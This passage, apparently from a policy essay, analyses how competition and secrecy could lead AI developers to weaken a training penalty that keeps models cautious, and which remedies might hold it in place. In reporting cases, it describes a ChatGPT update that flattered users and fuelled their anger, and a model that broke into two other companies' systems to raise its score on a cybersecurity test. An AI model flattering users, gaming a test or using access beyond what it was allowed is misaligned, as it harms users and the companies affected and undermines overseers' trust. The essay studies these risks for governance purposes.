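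Outsiders can't see the penalty weight either. They can test how a model behaves, but a cautious answer could come from a penalty, from the training examples or from written instructions. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June 2026 blog post on pausing AI development, considered training runs much easier to hide than missile silos and wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". A change in the penalty weight would be even easier to hide, because it needs no data centre or electricity beyond what the training run already uses.

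In the two-firm example, an expected fine of more than 5 would remove the temptation to drop the pessimism penalty. If an inspector had a 50% chance of noticing that a firm had dropped it, the fine would have to be more than 10. If the chance was 1%, the fine would have to be more than 500, which is five times the value of the whole market.

Even people inside the company get a misleading picture, because test scores measure the performance lost to the penalty but not the harm it prevents. Suppose the risks in the earlier table are annual, and a firm lowers λ from 2.3 to 0.7. Its chance of an accident rises from 1% to 5% a year, but it still has an 86% chance of going three years without one. If it does, its managers would see better scores and no accidents, and might reasonably conclude that the old setting was too cautious and lower λ again.

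A penalty can also weaken without anyone changing its weight. For example, adding reward signals that double an action's advantage has the same effect as halving the weight of a KL penalty. Something similar happened to a different restraint at OpenAI in 2025.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said it had made several changes that each looked like an improvement, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

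Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.7. At 60% it still leads by 0.4, so a developer who made that change might see little difference in behaviour. Once the primary signal has less than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, even if no one decided to remove the restraint.

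OpenAI's process for approving the update also favoured what it could measure. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the update on the strength of the measured results. A pessimism penalty would be vulnerable to the same process, because any loss in performance would appear in the user tests, while a few testers' unease when the penalty was relaxed might be the only evidence that it had helped.

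This is an analogy, because the restraint that weakened was a reward signal, not a penalty for uncertainty. OpenAI also doesn't attribute the launch to a competitor, so the episode is better evidence that a company can weaken a restraint while trying to please its users than that competition makes companies reckless.

OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good.

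So a company can restore a restraint within days when its absence immediately annoys or alarms many people. Such a harm has a high s in the incentive model. But the harms that pessimism is meant to prevent may be rare and hard to trace to a training setting. If the update had made the model slightly more likely to take a disastrous action, say once in a million conversations, two days of monitoring would probably not have revealed it.

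### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in the same month as the update, if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

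The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's unprotected system is available. In the incentive model, this lowers H·p, the expected harm that the firm's caution can still prevent. If H·p falls from 100 to 50, even a firm that bears all the harm would reduce λ from 2.3 to 1.6.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may not be enough. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which would in effect set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is a stronger barrier, though it depends on OpenAI's own judgement. The clause permits a reduction but doesn't show that OpenAI has made one. It would also be hard to apply to a pessimism penalty, because OpenAI could hardly confirm that a rival had lowered an unpublished penalty.

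Anthropic went further in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy set out the protections each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause if they weren't ready. The new version dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

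In the policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the commitment in anticipation, before any rival had forced it to choose.

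The policy replaces the old promise with some commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections. This resembles the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

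This is the strongest of the cases for erosion, because the company itself gives competition as a reason. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. But the policy governs when a company should stop training, not how a model should value uncertain actions, so this too is an analogy. Observers could also compare the old policy text with the new one, whereas they would have had nothing to compare if Anthropic had lowered a penalty weight instead.

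A company can also drop a promise and still behave cautiously. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even where none of its conditional commitments applied, and later that year it did pause.

### Commercial reasons to stay cautious

Reward hacking can set back the company that owns the model. In July 2026, Axios reported that a model had broken into the systems of two other AI companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. When rivals are only months apart, a delay of weeks matters, so a company that expects one has a selfish reason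 to restrain its models.

These incidents are more relevant to pessimism than the policy changes are, because they involve an agent that found an unwelcome route to a high score. But they don't show that a pessimism penalty would have helped. A model that has practised on many cybersecurity exercises has seen plenty of break-ins, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions might not have applied to another one. Better isolation from the internet might also have stopped the break-ins with less loss of performance. Commercial pressure favours whichever safeguard prevents embarrassing incidents at the lowest cost, and that may not be pessimism.

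Policy analyst Will Rinehart makes a broader argument for optimism in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026). He says the pressure to release better models has also pushed companies to build better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations with a model to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A second model then scores any misbehaviour. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply while capabilities rose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved, though Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

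This is good evidence that competition doesn't always make models worse behaved. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, since the companies might have built the same tools without it, and xAI faced the same market. Rinehart also quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcoming a metric that researchers can work to improve. A company that trains against such a metric will reduce the misbehaviour it detects, but the metric won't cover harms that no auditor thought to look for. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not survive the next large jump in capability.

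Rinehart's view of safety is also indirectly an argument against pessimism. He follows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that they miss out on this knowledge if they stop experimenting. A pessimistic agent likewise misses out on knowledge when it never tries a novel action. The argument is persuasive where people can correct the mistakes, but pessimism is most valuable for avoiding irreversible ones.

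By late 2026 some companies were giving up more than a few weeks of training. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Six days later, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

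Lotz reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. It announced all this less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors might have preferred news of new products.

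A company can be cautious about when it trains and releases a model without making the model itself more pessimistic. But the company's caution can make pessimism in the model more profitable. Suppose a model would earn 100 if released, and a pessimism penalty would make it 20% less valuable. The penalty loses the company 20 if it would have released the model anyway, but earns it 80 if it would otherwise have held the model back. A firm with a powerful model that it can't safely sell therefore has the strongest commercial reason to develop pessimism, provided that the penalty would make the model safe enough to release.

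Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also describes pressure toward responsible practices. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This works only for practices that people outside the company know about, so a developer would have to publicize its pessimism penalty to benefit.

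Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to stay ahead, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Mowshowitz responds to Anthropic's claim to have sacrificed revenue for its mission by saying that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't. The delays of 2026 support the first half of that judgement, but they are recent, and because they are voluntary, Anthropic could end them at any time.

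### What could hold a penalty in place

The most dependable remedy is to reduce what a company loses by using pessimism, because the company then keeps it out of self-interest. For the firm that bears a fifth of the harm, halving that loss doubles the best λ, from 0.7 to 1.4. Penalties that apply only to chosen questions, such as whether an action is a lie, might reduce the loss, as might reward models that are pessimistic only where human ratings are scarce. It also matters whether the company loses money or time, because it can buy more computing power to run an ensemble of models but can't recover the weeks it loses if the penalty delays a launch.

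Outsiders could see that a penalty had been relaxed if the developer published how often its agents take actions that are rare in their training data and how often they ask for help, and explained any large change from one model to the next. Outsiders would learn little from the penalty's weight alone. Anthropic already publishes a log of changes to its safety policy, and a developer could log changes to a model's restraints in the same way.

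Trade secrecy can make it hard for the public to notice that a company has dropped a pessimism penalty. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, but allows it to remove sensitive details such as training methods, which could easily include a penalty weight. The company must still show the complete report to at least 200 employees. When outside experts review a report, they also see the removed passages and publish an opinion on whether the company had good reason to remove them. An employee or reviewer could notice that a penalty had disappeared even if the public could not, as long as the report mentioned the penalty in the first place.

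Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could check for themselves. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei writes that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. An assessor could compare the settings of a training run with those of the previous run and ask why a number had changed. In the two-firm example, raising the chance of detection from 1% to 50% cuts the fine needed from 500 to 10. But the assessor would have to know which settings matter, and the company could later reduce the assessor's access unless a law required it.

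The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't prescribe a pessimism penalty, so a company could replace one with a different safeguard and still comply.

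Companies also separate what the law demands from what they choose to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the Act, while its Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the legal requirements. If OpenAI adopted a penalty as one of those extra practices, it could later weaken the penalty without breaking the law. A regulator could prevent this by holding a company to the safeguards it described when arguing that a model was safe.

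Liability affects s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. Amodei wants any new US law to leave existing liability in place, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the regulations. Amodei adds that liability is not enough on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an accident would do 1,000 of harm and the company's assets are worth 200, s can't exceed 0.2, however strict the courts are. Insurance would raise that limit, and an insurer would have its own reasons to ask about the penalty.

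A standard of reasonable care is also weak because courts often consider what other firms do. If no developer uses a pessimism penalty, a victim will struggle to argue that leaving it out was careless. Suppose a court did set the standard at λ = 2.3, and a firm that met it owed nothing. Meeting it would cost the firm 23. A firm with assets worth a fifth of the harm could instead choose λ = 0.7 and expect to lose only about 17 in total, including what it would pay for accidents. The standard would change the firm's behaviour only if the firm stood to bear more than about 37% of the harm.
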